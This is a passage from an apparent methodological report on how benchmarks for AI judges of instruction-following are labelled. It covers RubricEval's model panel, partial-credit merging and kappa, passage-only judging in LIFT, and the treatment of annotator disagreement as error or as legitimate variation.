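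The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports that NIST's annotators and the model GPT-OSS 120B made separate sets of three-level labels. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Mini supplied the 7,961 labels that people hadn't completed, and notes that someone still has to check how reliable the labels are. The RAGTIME track counts partial support as no support when it scores a system, because the label doesn't record which part of the sentence lacks support.

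### Letting a panel of models settle the labels

RubricEval goes further and leaves almost all of the labelling to models. Pan and colleagues started with 20,685 constraints written or checked by people, then had nine open models respond to the instructions. The labels are yes or no, and the procedure has three steps.

1. Four judges each check a response against its whole list of constraints. They are DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If they all agree on a constraint, it drops out.
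2. The same four judges recheck each remaining constraint separately and give reasons. If they now agree, their verdict becomes the label and the constraint joins the Easy subset.
3. If they still disagree, two further models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four judges' reasons and each give a verdict. If these two *meta-judges* agree, the constraint joins the Hard subset with their verdict as its label. If not, it drops out.

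This left 2,034 constraints in the Easy subset and 1,452 in the Hard one, or 17% of the original number.

Pan and colleagues built a reference set of 506 items to test the procedure. Two people labelled the items separately and settled their differences by discussion.

| How the label was decided | Items | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four judges agree | Undisputed | 96.6% | 0.93 |
| Majority of the four judges | Disputed | 69.5% | 0.39 |
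| o3 alone | Disputed | 79.9% | 0.60 |
| Both meta-judges agree | Disputed | 85.4% | 0.69 |

Unanimous verdicts were nearly always right on this set, but majority votes on disputed items had poor accuracy. The meta-judges did better, though the last two rows may not cover the same items. If the 85.4% excludes items on which the meta-judges disagreed, the exclusion would raise accuracy even without better judgments from either model.

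For example, suppose o3 is right on 80 of 100 disputed items. The two meta-judges disagree on 15 of the 100, and o3 is right on about half of those. Of the remaining 85, o3 is right on 72 or 73, or about 85%, which matches the published accuracy without any improvement in o3's judgment. The paper doesn't report how often the meta-judges disagreed, so readers can't separate the benefit of reading the other judges' reasons from the benefit of leaving out difficult items.

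The meta-judges also aren't independent of the first four judges or of each other, because both read those four judges' reasons. If all four judges overlook the same violation, their reasons won't mention it, and if the four agree, no meta-judge sees the case.

In the project's most independent check, which came at the end, two people separately labelled a random sample of 160 finished items, again settling differences by discussion. Their labels matched RubricEval's on 85.0% of the items, with a kappa of 0.702. Pan and colleagues take this as confirmation that the procedure is reliable, but the finished labels seem to be less accurate than the reference set suggested. If the Easy labels were 96.6% correct and the Hard ones 85.4%, people should have agreed with about 92% of a sample with the benchmark's mix, which is above the observed figure's 95% interval of roughly 79% to 90%.

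One possible reason is that Pan and colleagues used the reference set to choose the procedure, which tends to make the chosen procedure look better than it is. Another is that half of the reference set is edited responses, which may be easier to judge than natural ones. Some of the 24 mismatches may also come from human errors or from constraints with no single right answer. Pan and colleagues show a case in which they consider the models' label more objective than the annotators'.

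### What discarding removes

RubricEval discards constraints that are very easy or very hard to judge. The first step removes those that are easy for every judge, which makes sense for a benchmark meant to separate good judges from weak ones. The last step removes those that the meta-judges can't settle, which probably include many borderline cases. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this last step may have removed some genuinely hard cases.

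The filter doesn't catch all borderline cases, however. Suppose that 30 of 100 disputed constraints are truly borderline and that each meta-judge, working independently, is as likely to say yes as no on them. They will agree on about 15 of the 30 by chance. If each is right on 90% of the 70 clear constraints, they will agree on about 57 of those. The benchmark then has about 72 constraints, of which 15, or 21%, are borderline.

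Discarding has therefore halved the number of borderline cases, but the remaining 15 have labels that look as settled as any other. A judge that gives the other defensible answer on these cases gets no credit. Real meta-judges who read the same reasons would agree more often than independent ones, so even more borderline cases would probably remain with firm labels.

Projects that resolve every disagreement by discussion have a similar problem, since the final label doesn't show that anyone disagreed. Both kinds of project could keep this information with almost no extra work by storing the original verdicts with the final label and flagging discarded items instead of deleting them. The constraints that RubricEval dropped in its last step may be more useful for research on borderline cases than the ones it kept.

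### When a tested model helped to make the test

Several models that helped to build RubricEval also appear in its results. The table shows some of the scores on the Hard subset, measured as balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's recall on yes and on no. A judge that always outputs yes would score 50%.

| Judge | Role in building the Hard subset | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Meta-judge | 84.8% |
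| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 75.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Meta-judge | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | None | 72.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | One of the four judges | 63.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | One of the four judges | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o | None | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One of the four judges | 55.7% |

The Hard subset includes only constraints on which the four judges disagreed, so at least one of them was wrong by the final label every time. Across the subset, the four can't have averaged more than 75% accuracy in that round, however good they are on other constraints. Their answers may change a little if they are retested, but the low scores of GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are partly a result of how Pan and colleagues chose the items.

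For o3, the effect is the opposite. Every label in the Hard subset is a verdict that o3 gave after reading the four judges' reasons. Its score of 84.8% therefore largely measures how often it reaches the same verdict without those reasons. The same is true of DeepSeek-R1, which scored only 73.6%, so taking part in the labelling doesn't guarantee a high score.

The ranking is still informative. Gemini 3 Pro had no part in the procedure and nearly matched o3, which would be hard to explain if the labels merely recorded o3's quirks. GPT-4o also had no part and did about as badly as Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the subset is hard for some uninvolved models too. Comparisons among uninvolved models are the most reliable. Comparing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5.1, for example, is unfair to Claude Sonnet 4.5 by an unknown amount.

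The Easy subset's labels are the four judges' unanimous verdicts. Those judges would score close to 100% on it almost by definition, and the published results for that subset leave them out.

### Labels that code can supply

Researchers can avoid disputes between annotators by using responses whose labels don't depend on anyone's opinion. The simplest source of such labels is a program that counts words or looks for a forbidden letter. In IF-RewardBench, 218 of the 842 instructions come from benchmarks that supply such programs, and Wen and colleagues used the programs in place of annotators.

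A program's answer doesn't depend on what a person or a judge thinks, and anyone can reproduce it. A sound program can expose a mistake that every annotator and judge has made. But it only establishes that the response passes the rule as programmed. If that rule is wrong, as with the ComplexBench limit that rejects a response of exactly 200 characters, the error will appear in every label.

Programs also fail on many constraints that look mechanical. Wen and colleagues give the example of ten titles with no more than eight words each. A program can easily count the words, but it first has to find the titles in a response that may also contain an introduction and comments. In another example, the model has to bold every adjective that expresses a feeling. A program can detect bold type, but someone still has to decide whether "bright" expresses a feeling in a particular sentence.

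### Edits that break or repair one constraint

An editor can also take a response with a known label and change just enough to reverse the label. In the fox response from MCJudgeBench, changing the second sentence to "A fox hops by a dark oak" makes the response obey the ban on "e" and still satisfy the other two constraints. Changing "a dark oak" to "the dark oak" then breaks the ban again by adding one "e".

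Pan and colleagues used such edits to double the size of their reference set, which started with 253 items that people had labelled. For the 120 items labelled yes, GPT-4.1 changed the response just enough to violate the constraint. For the 133 labelled no, it repaired the response. Annotators checked every edit and kept only those that worked. The resulting set is exactly half yes and half no, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

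Pairs like these test whether a judge detects the one change that affects the correct verdict. If it gives the same verdict before and after the edit, one verdict must be wrong, no matter how fluent or well argued both responses are. A researcher could count a pair as passed only when the judge gets both versions right, which makes it harder to score well by luck than if each version were counted separately.

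The annotators checked each edit against the target constraint, so the labels for the response's other constraints may no longer hold. For instance, adding a sentence to supply a missing detail could push the text over its word limit. The new label also depends on the old one. If the annotators had wrongly passed a response that was then edited to break the constraint, both versions would violate it but have opposite labels, unless someone noticed the mistake during the check.

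GPT-4.1 was also one of the four judges that Pan and colleagues tested on this set. A model asked to break a constraint tends to produce a violation that it can detect, so its own edits may be easier for it to judge than other people's mistakes. The paper criticises earlier benchmarks for relying on artificial failures, and the finished RubricEval contains only unedited responses.

### Responses written to satisfy or violate

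*SEQUOR* goes further and has models write both compliant and violating responses from scratch. Its developers paired 500 constraints with 500 everyday questions and had two models each write one compliant and one violating answer for every pair. They inspected only a subset of the 2,000 answers by hand, so for most answers the gold label records which kind the model was told to write.

The four candidate judges recognised between 98.1% and 98.8% of the violations, but accepted only 84.9% to 91.1% of the answers meant to comply. The pattern is reversed in IF-RewardBench, where judges have more trouble with violations. The simplest explanation is that violations written on request are more blatant than natural ones. The two benchmarks also use different measures and mixes of labels, so the contrast isn't exact.

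The lower scores on answers meant to comply are harder to interpret, because an attempt to satisfy a constraint can fail, while violating one on purpose is easy. If 8% of these answers actually broke the constraint, a perfect judge would score 92% on them, barely above the best judge's 91.1%. Without human labels on all of these answers, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from judging errors and how much from answers that failed to comply.

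The choice of constraints also made the test easier. *SEQUOR* first removed subjective constraints, such as a request for a creative response. It then kept a constraint only if three judges (GPT-oss-120B, GLM-4.7 and a version of Qwen3) all gave the same verdict in at least 70% of the contexts tried. Those three models were later among the four candidates, so selecting for their agreement probably raised their scores. RubricEval's Hard subset did the opposite and selected items on which its judges disagreed, which lowered their scores.

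This filter is reasonable for the benchmark's own purpose. *SEQUOR* measures how well models keep to constraints over 50-turn conversations, which requires constraints that a judge can apply consistently. The validation supports using GPT-oss-120B on clear constraints and blatant violations, but it provides little evidence about how the judge would rate a response in which a model slips on one constraint after trying to follow it for 40 turns.

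### What construction cannot decide

Developers could fill some of this gap by instructing a model to write partial responses. If a prompt asks for eight camping items, the model could list six, and a program could confirm the count. The benchmark would then contain as many partial cases as its developers wanted, including combinations that are rare in natural responses.

For tone, the same method settles only some of the labels. A researcher could take a formal letter of ten sentences and rewrite one sentence in slang, then two, and so on up to ten. The researcher would know exactly how many sentences in each version are informal, and the labels for the original letter and the all-slang version would be obvious. But the count doesn't determine whether a letter with one informal sentence is a yes or a partial, or whether partial becomes no at five sentences or at eight. Annotators would still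 have to decide, and careful ones could draw the boundaries in different places.

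## Experiments that change the labels, the wording or the text shown

Researchers can try to avoid such disputes by dropping the partial label, rewording the constraint, or showing the judge only the relevant part of the response. Several experiments have tested one of these changes and measured how well AI judges then agreed with people. In the main ones, researchers didn't have people label the responses again, so they compared the judge's labels under the new conditions with human labels given under the old ones.

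### Two labels or three

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for deep-research agents, which are AI systems that search the web and write long reports. Experts wrote its 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria. Three commercial agents each answered every prompt, producing 303 reports. Nine experts labelled these reports, and three AI judges checked them using a prompt that offered the labels "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied".

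Macro-F1 between the judges and the experts was 0.53 to 0.57 with three labels and 0.72 to 0.76 with two. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit "introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power".

However, they derived the two-label answers from the three-label verdicts by counting every partial as not satisfied, rather than collecting a separate set. An invented example with 100 criteria shows how much this relabeling alone can change the results.

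| Human label | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partial | Judge: not satisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| satisfied | 40 | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| partial | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| not satisfied | 2 | 8 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 22 | 28 | 100 |

The F1 scores are 0.80 for satisfied, 0.29 for partial and 0.69 for not satisfied, so macro-F1 is 0.59. Merging partial into not satisfied gives this table:

| Human label | Judge: satisfied | Judge: not satisfied |
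|---|---|---|
| satisfied | 40 | 10 |
| not satisfied | 10 | 40 |

Both F1 scores are now 0.80, and so is macro-F1. It rose by 21 points, slightly more than the study's average of 18 or 19, although neither the judge nor the human changed any decisions.

The merge turned 14 disagreements between partial and not satisfied into agreements and removed the weakest label from the macro-F1 average. It also raised the chance score, which is what a judge would get by guessing at random while using each label as often as the experts did, from about 1/3 with three labels to 1/2 with two. The real judges covered about 32% of the distance from the chance score to a perfect score with three labels and 46% with two, so the higher chance score explains only part of the gain.

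The more useful figure in the example is the F1 of 0.29 on "partial", which shows that the judge and the human use the label differently. Sharma and colleagues report only the average over the labels. Even a low score on "partial" wouldn't show that the label is ambiguous, because the judges might be bad at a distinction that experts make consistently. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know how well experts agree with each other on "partial".

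The merge makes scoring stricter on criteria that describe good qualities but more lenient on the benchmark's negative criteria, which describe errors and subtract points from a report that makes them. If a report partly makes such an error, the three-label scheme subtracts half the points, while the two-label scheme counts the partial as "not satisfied" and subtracts none.

### Some merge always raises kappa

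Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, proves that in any agreement table with three or more labels, apart from trivial cases, merging some pair of labels raises kappa and merging some other pair lowers it.

The proof rests on a simple condition. Merging labels i and j raises kappa when

(observed i–j disagreements) ÷ (i–j disagreements expected by chance) > (1 − A_o) ÷ (1 − A_e)

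The right-hand side is the same ratio computed over all disagreements. Merging the two labels therefore helps when people and the judge confuse them more than they confuse labels in general. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.34 ÷ 0.622, or 0.55.

| Labels merged | Observed ÷ expected | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| partial and not satisfied | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
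| satisfied and partial | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| satisfied and not satisfied | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Treating "partial" as satisfied raises agreement almost as much as treating it as not satisfied, so the figures are a poor guide to which way a benchmark should merge the labels, or whether it should merge them at all. Warrens notes that a rise in kappa after merging two labels can be a sign that people easily confuse them, but warns against choosing categories on statistical grounds alone, because the merged categories may be more reliable yet no longer make sense.

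Merging two labels is easier to defend if nobody uses the distinction between them. *GANDR* (2026), a paper on AI-written legal answers, compares a judge with two annotators on 120 items, using a five-point scale. Both annotators gave a 5 to every item that the judge rated 4. Merging 4 and 5 raises exact agreement to 86% and changes no pass/fail decision. By the same reasoning, a benchmark that passes only full compliance can safely merge "partial" with "no", but a developer who wants to reward a model for nine hotel reviews out of ten needs to keep them separate.

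### Did partial credit change the ranking?

The agents' scores give some support to the claim that partial credit doesn't improve discriminative power. A partial label earns half of a criterion's weight under the three-label scheme and nothing under the other scheme, so twice the difference between an agent's two scores is the net weight of its partial labels.

| Agent | Three labels | Two labels | Weight of partials |
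|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.677 | 0.615 | 12% |
| OpenAI | 0.664 | 0.597 | 13% |
| Perplexity | 0.566 | 0.487 | 16% |

The ranking is the same with two labels as with three, but it had little chance to change, because there are only three agents and most of their verdicts affect the score the same way under both schemes. With two labels, OpenAI's agent is 1.8 points behind Gemini's. To catch up under the three-label scheme, it would have needed 3.6 points more weight on partial verdicts than Gemini's agent, and it had about one point more. Partial credit could still help to separate closer systems, or two drafts by the same model.

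### Testing the label itself

To isolate the effect of offering a "partial" label, a researcher would have to vary the labels offered to people and judges. Half of the annotators, chosen at random, would choose between two labels, and the other half would choose among three for the same responses. Each judge would run with both the two-label and three-label prompts. The researcher would then merge the three-label answers into two labels and compare them with the answers from people who were offered only two.

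These two sets of labels could easily differ. If a report meets a criterion except for one small detail, an annotator with three options might label it partial, which the merge would record as a failure. With only two options, the same annotator might have ignored the detail and labeled it satisfied. If the merged labels proved as consistent as the two-label ones, there would be no reason to avoid collecting partials, since anyone who wanted two labels could merge them later.

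Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a similar design for numerical scales. Twelve people and six AI judges scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The people used the three scales in random order and saw the items in a new order each time. Agreement between the average human score and the average AI score was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on the 0–10 scale, so it didn't fall steadily as the range widened. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the study tested the range of numbers and not the number of available answers. The design would suit a test of the label "partial", but the result doesn't predict the outcome of that test.

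*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small study, changed the set of labels. Its author first checked an AI judge's verdicts on 30 parts of model responses and agreed with 28 of them. Both disagreements involved an answer with an extra claim attached, a case the guideline hadn't defined, so the author added a label for it. In the next sample of 30, the author and the judge agreed on only 18, and kappa fell from 0.89 to 0.45.

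Five of the twelve disagreements were the author's mistakes, three were extra claims that the judge had missed, and four were borderline. The second sample contained different responses, so the drop doesn't isolate the new label's effect. Some of the earlier agreement may also have been superficial, because neither the author nor the judge could record an extra claim with the old labels.

Removing a label doesn't eliminate borderline responses either. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compares three judges with experts on criteria that a response either satisfies or doesn't. The judges agreed with 89% to 98% of the violations the experts found, but were stricter overall about what counted as satisfied. The paper's likely explanation is that judges and experts interpret partial fulfilment differently. Without a middle label, that difference becomes a disagreement about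 whether the response satisfies the criterion.

### Short examples and long expansions

Sharma and colleagues also tested the wording of their criteria. In one version, a model removed only the short lists of examples in brackets. In another, a model expanded each criterion with definitions, details and further examples. The table gives macro-F1 against the experts' labels.

| Labels | Agent | Examples removed | Original criteria | Expanded by a model |
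|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Two | Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| Two | OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |
| Three | Perplexity | 0.523 | 0.559 | 0.371 |
| Three | Gemini | 0.539 | 0.567 | 0.417 |
| Three | OpenAI | 0.532 | 0.557 | 0.387 |

The examples are worth between one and four points. They were part of the criteria the experts wrote, so the experts had probably read them before labelling. Removing them left the judge with less information than the experts had. The judge's prompt also presents the examples as correct answers, though not the only ones, so they may help by supplying facts the judge lacks as well as by making the criterion clearer.

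Expansion lowered agreement by 15 to 22 points. With two labels, the judge scored 0.51 to 0.56, not far above the 0.50 expected from random guessing. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the expansions changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis. This is likely because they told the model to write a single sentence of about 100 words, preserving the original intent but also adding any information that might be missing.

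Suppose a criterion requires a report on a medical treatment to mention side effects, and the report mentions nausea. An expert would label the criterion satisfied. If the expanded criterion also lists dizziness, liver damage and the frequency of each, a judge could reasonably label the same report partial, which the two-label scheme counts as a failure. The judge would disagree with the expert because it applied a different criterion, and it may have applied that criterion correctly.

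The result is good evidence against expanding criteria after people have labelled the responses, but much weaker evidence that long criteria confuse judges. Experts could settle the question by labelling a sample of reports against the expanded criteria. If the judge agreed well with those labels, the problem was the changed content, not the length.

Another experiment suggests that the added content is the problem. Han and Kim had a model rewrite whole sets of criteria once and told it not to introduce new requirements. Agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on each of their three datasets. The models and tasks were different, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it shows that machine rewriting doesn't have to be harmful.

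### One question at a time

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, likewise changed what judges read while keeping existing human scores. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B judged school essays and the expert answers from InFoBench. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters order pairs of items. Tau is 1 when the raters always agree on the order, 0 when their orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

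For essays, they combined extra context, a separate call to the judge for each criterion, and examples of high, medium and low scores. This combination gave GPT-4o its best agreement with people on all 13 criteria, with gains of 0.002 to 0.115 over asking about all criteria in one call. Llama's results were less consistent. On three criteria for one essay topic, adding examples and context to separate calls significantly lowered its agreement with people.

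The InFoBench results bear more directly on constraint checking.

| Judge | All questions in one call | One call per question | One call per question, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

Asking the questions separately made a very large difference to both judges. When they received all the questions at once, they answered mostly yes. When they received them separately, their mix of answers was closer to the experts'. Huynh and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, in which an early impression of a response influences every later answer. MCJudgeBench's human annotators had a rule against this. The finding supports the step in RubricEval where judges recheck disputed constraints one at a time.

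The examples barely mattered here, probably because they came from other instructions. An example of a response that meets "each review is one sentence" is little help in judging "the summary mentions the price". In the essay task, by contrast, every example answered the same question as the text the judge was scoring, and in ResearchRubrics the examples were part of the criterion itself. A developer who adds examples to a constraint should write them for that constraint, which is a lot of work when every instruction has its own list of constraints.

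### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

When a panel of judges disagrees about a criterion, a developer might conclude that the criterion is unclear and rewrite it. If agreement then rises, the developer can't tell whether choosing disputed criteria mattered or whether rewriting any criteria would have helped. Han and Kim designed their experiment to separate these possibilities.

They split each rating guideline into smaller clauses and had five judges apply them to a development set. They ranked the clauses by how often pairs of judges disagreed, then had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the most disputed ones, up to half of the clauses for each quality and never more than five. This came to 23 clauses across three datasets. In a control version, the same model rewrote 23 other clauses with the same prompt. They used no human labels to choose or edit the clauses.

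The datasets were SummEval (expert ratings of news summaries), HealthBench (physicians' verdicts on medical conversations) and USR (ratings of chat replies). The table shows changes in agreement, with 95% intervals in brackets. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among the judges, while the measure of agreement with people depends on the dataset.

| Dataset | Among judges, against the original | Among judges, against the control | With people, against the original |
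|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, the judges agreed more with each other, and the control shows that most of this gain came from choosing the disputed clauses. But the experiment did not detect any improvement in the judges' agreement with the experts, though the interval allows for a small one of about 0.02.

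On the other two datasets, no change met the criteria that Han and Kim set in advance. On USR, the gain in agreement among judges was below their minimum of 0.05. On HealthBench, the drop in agreement with people wasn't significant after they corrected for nine comparisons. HealthBench was also a weak test of the method, because the five rewritten criteria covered only 15% of its evaluation items.

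The earlier river example shows how judges can come to agree without becoming more accurate. If an editor rewrites "in Portugal" as "wholly inside Portugal", five judges who were split will probably all agree. If the annotators had counted rivers that cross the border, all five will now be wrong about the Tagus. The judges' disagreement showed that the wording was ambiguous, but not which reading the annotators had used.

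Han and Kim therefore recommend that developers use disagreement between judges only to find unclear clauses. To settle what a clause means, they recommend going back to the instructions the annotators followed or collecting a few human labels. Their comparison with the control fits this advice. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after rewriting the disputed clauses than after rewriting the others, by 0.007 to 0.022, though none of these differences was clearly different from zero.

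The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, so the edits might have suited those judges best. However, the gain on SummEval was not confined to the Claude judges. Average kappa rose from 0.71 to 0.76 among them, and from 0.58 to 0.65 among three small judges from different companies, including one Claude model.

In their preliminary checks, they also found a wording problem that no definition of "partial" would solve. One HealthBench criterion passes a response only if it does *not* ask the user follow-up questions. Given a response made up entirely of follow-up questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that it failed but then marked the criterion as met. A constraint such as "does not use the letter e" could cause the same error, so a guideline should specify that "yes" means the response obeys the ban.

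### Showing the judge only the relevant passage

In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) changed how much of the response a judge could see. In most of their benchmark's tasks, a model writes a document from an outline, and each constraint applies to one section or to a single table, list or piece of code within it. The outline therefore shows which text each constraint applies to.

One experiment used 305 pairs of a constraint and a response. Human annotators had labelled the constraint as met in 227 pairs and violated in 78. In one condition, judges received the full request, with all its constraints, and the whole document. In the other, they received only the passage the constraint applied to and a short request that named the topic and the section. Judges assessed one constraint at a time in both conditions.

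| Judge | Text shown | Met constraints accepted (of 227) | Violations caught (of 78) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "met" | | 227 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Whole document | 205 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Passage | 131 | 49 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Whole document | 224 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Passage | 221 | 33 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

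When shown the whole document, both judges accepted nearly everything and did little better than a judge that always answers "met". When shown only the passage, Gemma caught 23 more violations and wrongly rejected three more compliant passages. Its macro-F1 rose from 0.541 to 0.730.

Qwen's result is less encouraging than its macro-F1 suggests. It caught many more violations, but it also rejected 96 compliant passages, and its accuracy fell from 69% to 59%. The narrower view made Qwen much more likely to reject a passage, but only slightly better at telling violations from compliant passages.

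Gemma missed 68 violations when it had the whole document and still missed 45 when it had the exact passage. On these numbers, finding the passage accounts for at most about a third of its misses, and it would need to become better at judging to catch the rest. Gemma's figures therefore don't support Goldstein and colleagues' conclusion that a judge with a long document fails mostly at finding the relevant passage rather than at assessing it.

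The two conditions also differ in the request, which changed from the full task to a line about one section. Many constraints begin with "The text should", and a judge given the whole document could take "the text" to mean all of it. Such a judge would accept a required point about the history of a tournament even if it appeared in the wrong section. A clearer test would keep the whole document, mark the passage the constraint applies to and tell the judge to assess only that. If this worked as well as cutting the document down, the judges' main difficulty would have been identifying which passage to assess, and they could still be given the full context.

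### What the annotators saw

The human annotators saw only the passage and the constraint when they labelled each pair, as the passage-only judges did. This suits the benchmark's rule that a constraint applies only to its own section, but it could favour the passage-only condition when a passage depends on text elsewhere. For example, a constraint may require a section to explain how a vaccine works, and the section may refer to "the three stages described above". An annotator who hadn't seen the earlier section might label the explanation incomplete, while someone who had read the whole document might accept it. If the judge given the whole document also accepted it, that judge would be marked wrong.

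The published counts allow a rough estimate of how much this could matter. In the worst case, each affected label is one where the annotator and Gemma both found a violation in the passage, but Gemma accepted the constraint when it saw the whole document. Correcting such a label lowers Gemma's passage score and raises its whole-document score. Correcting 18 such labels (6% of the sample) would make the two scores equal, at about 0.59. If Gemma had accepted most of the affected passages, as it did with violations in general, it would take about 40 corrections. The true number of affected labels could be close to zero, since many sections of a reference-style document make sense without the rest, but nobody has checked.

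To check this, annotators would need to label the same pairs with the whole document available and the governed passage marked. A small sample may not be enough. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) tests whether people agree less on 50 items with misleading images than on 50 with matching ones. It finds no significant difference, but for one group of three annotators the interval includes an effect twice as large as the one observed. For LIFT, it would be natural to start by relabelling all 78 violations, because the worst case depends entirely on how many of those labels change.

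Passage-only judging also depends on having the right passage. LIFT's outline supplies it, but most instructions have no outline, so a person or a model must first find the text that a constraint covers. ComplexBench has a model do this before code applies a rule. If the model extracts only the body of an email when the word limit also covers the greeting, the count will be wrong even if the code works correctly. Some constraints, such as a ban on the letter "e" or a requirement that a report not contradict itself, apply to the whole response, so none of it can be cut.

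## When more than one label is defensible

Better rules, more training and a second reviewer settle many disagreements between annotators, but some remain even when everyone has read the text carefully. For example, annotators could still label the earlier reply to a customer that ends "This decision is final" as either "yes" or "partial" for friendly tone.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where an item has more than one correct label. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) describes two causes. An instruction is ambiguous if it lacks the context needed to tell what the speaker meant, as with rivers "in Portugal". It is vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as friendliness. Asking the user would usually clear up an ambiguity, but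 it may not help with vagueness, because someone who wants a friendly letter may have no exact threshold in mind.

Lee and colleagues concede that some of MCJudgeBench's constraints may have more than one defensible label. Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, go further and class complex instruction following as a whole as ill-defined, meaning that no fixed standard determines success. That seems too sweeping for single constraints, since whether a response stays within 50 characters has a definite answer. Zhou and Shbita allow for this by recommending that programs handle such checks.

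### Is disagreement error or information?

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, treat disagreement as error. They assume that every item has one true label, which nobody observes directly, and that each annotator has their own error rates, such as how often they say yes when the truth is partial. The probability that the true label is k is then proportional to

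(share of items whose true label is k) × (each annotator's chance of giving the label they gave, if the truth is k)

with one factor for each annotator.

Suppose 90% of constraints are truly yes and 10% truly partial. Ana and Ben are lenient, so they say yes to 95% of the true yeses but also to 60% of the true partials. Cleo says partial for 90% of the true partials and for only 2% of the true yeses. If Ana and Ben label a constraint yes and Cleo labels it partial, the two possibilities have these weights:

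yes: 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.016

partial: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.032

"Partial" is twice as likely, although most annotators said "yes". In practice, nobody knows the error rates in advance. The method starts from a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each person's error rates from it. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

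This approach suits constraints with a definite answer. If three annotators out of ten overlook the e's in "near", "lone" and "tree", the fox response still breaks the ban. Labeling it "30% yes" would treat their mistake as a legitimate difference of opinion. A single label is also convenient for a developer who has to decide whether to reward a response.

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) rejects the assumption that every item has one true label, arguing that disagreement can come from ambiguous content and underspecified guidelines as well as from the annotators. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues that variation in labels is often genuine and that researchers should keep it. This position is strongest for constraints like the friendly tone. If the gold label is yes, a judgment of partial counts as just as wrong as no, even though many careful readers would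 also choose partial. Dawid and Skene's model can represent uncertainty about which label is true, but it cannot represent two labels that are both right.

The model that Guerdan and colleagues propose allows for both positions. It separates the labels that an annotator would stand by after careful work from the labels they actually give. Someone who missed the "e" in "tree" will change their label once a colleague points to it, while someone who finds the letter's last line cold probably won't. A project could therefore show annotators the disputed evidence before deciding whether to keep both labels. It should hide the other person's label, because people tend to follow a label they can see.

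### What a forced choice hides

Most projects use *forced choice*, in which each annotator picks exactly one label. In a paper that first appeared as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan and colleagues compare forced choice with asking each annotator for every label they find reasonable. They call the result a response set, which this report also calls an *acceptable set*.

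Suppose two groups of ten people label the letter's tone. In the divided group, each person accepts only one label. In the flexible group, eight people accept both "yes" and "partial," and they split evenly when forced to choose one.

| | Divided group | Flexible group |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only yes | 6 | 2 |
| Accept only partial | 4 | 0 |
| Accept both | 0 | 8 |
| **Forced choice: yes / partial** | 6 / 4 | 6 / 4 |
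| **Would accept yes** | 6 | 10 |
| **Would accept partial** | 4 | 8 |

The forced choices are identical, but only four people in the divided group would accept partial, compared with eight in the flexible one. Let c be the share of people who accept both labels. If they pick yes half the time, then

0.6 = (share who accept only yes) + 0.5 × c

Any value of c from 0 to 0.8 fits this equation, and the two groups are at the ends of that range. More annotators would make the estimate of 0.6 more precise but would not narrow the range for c.

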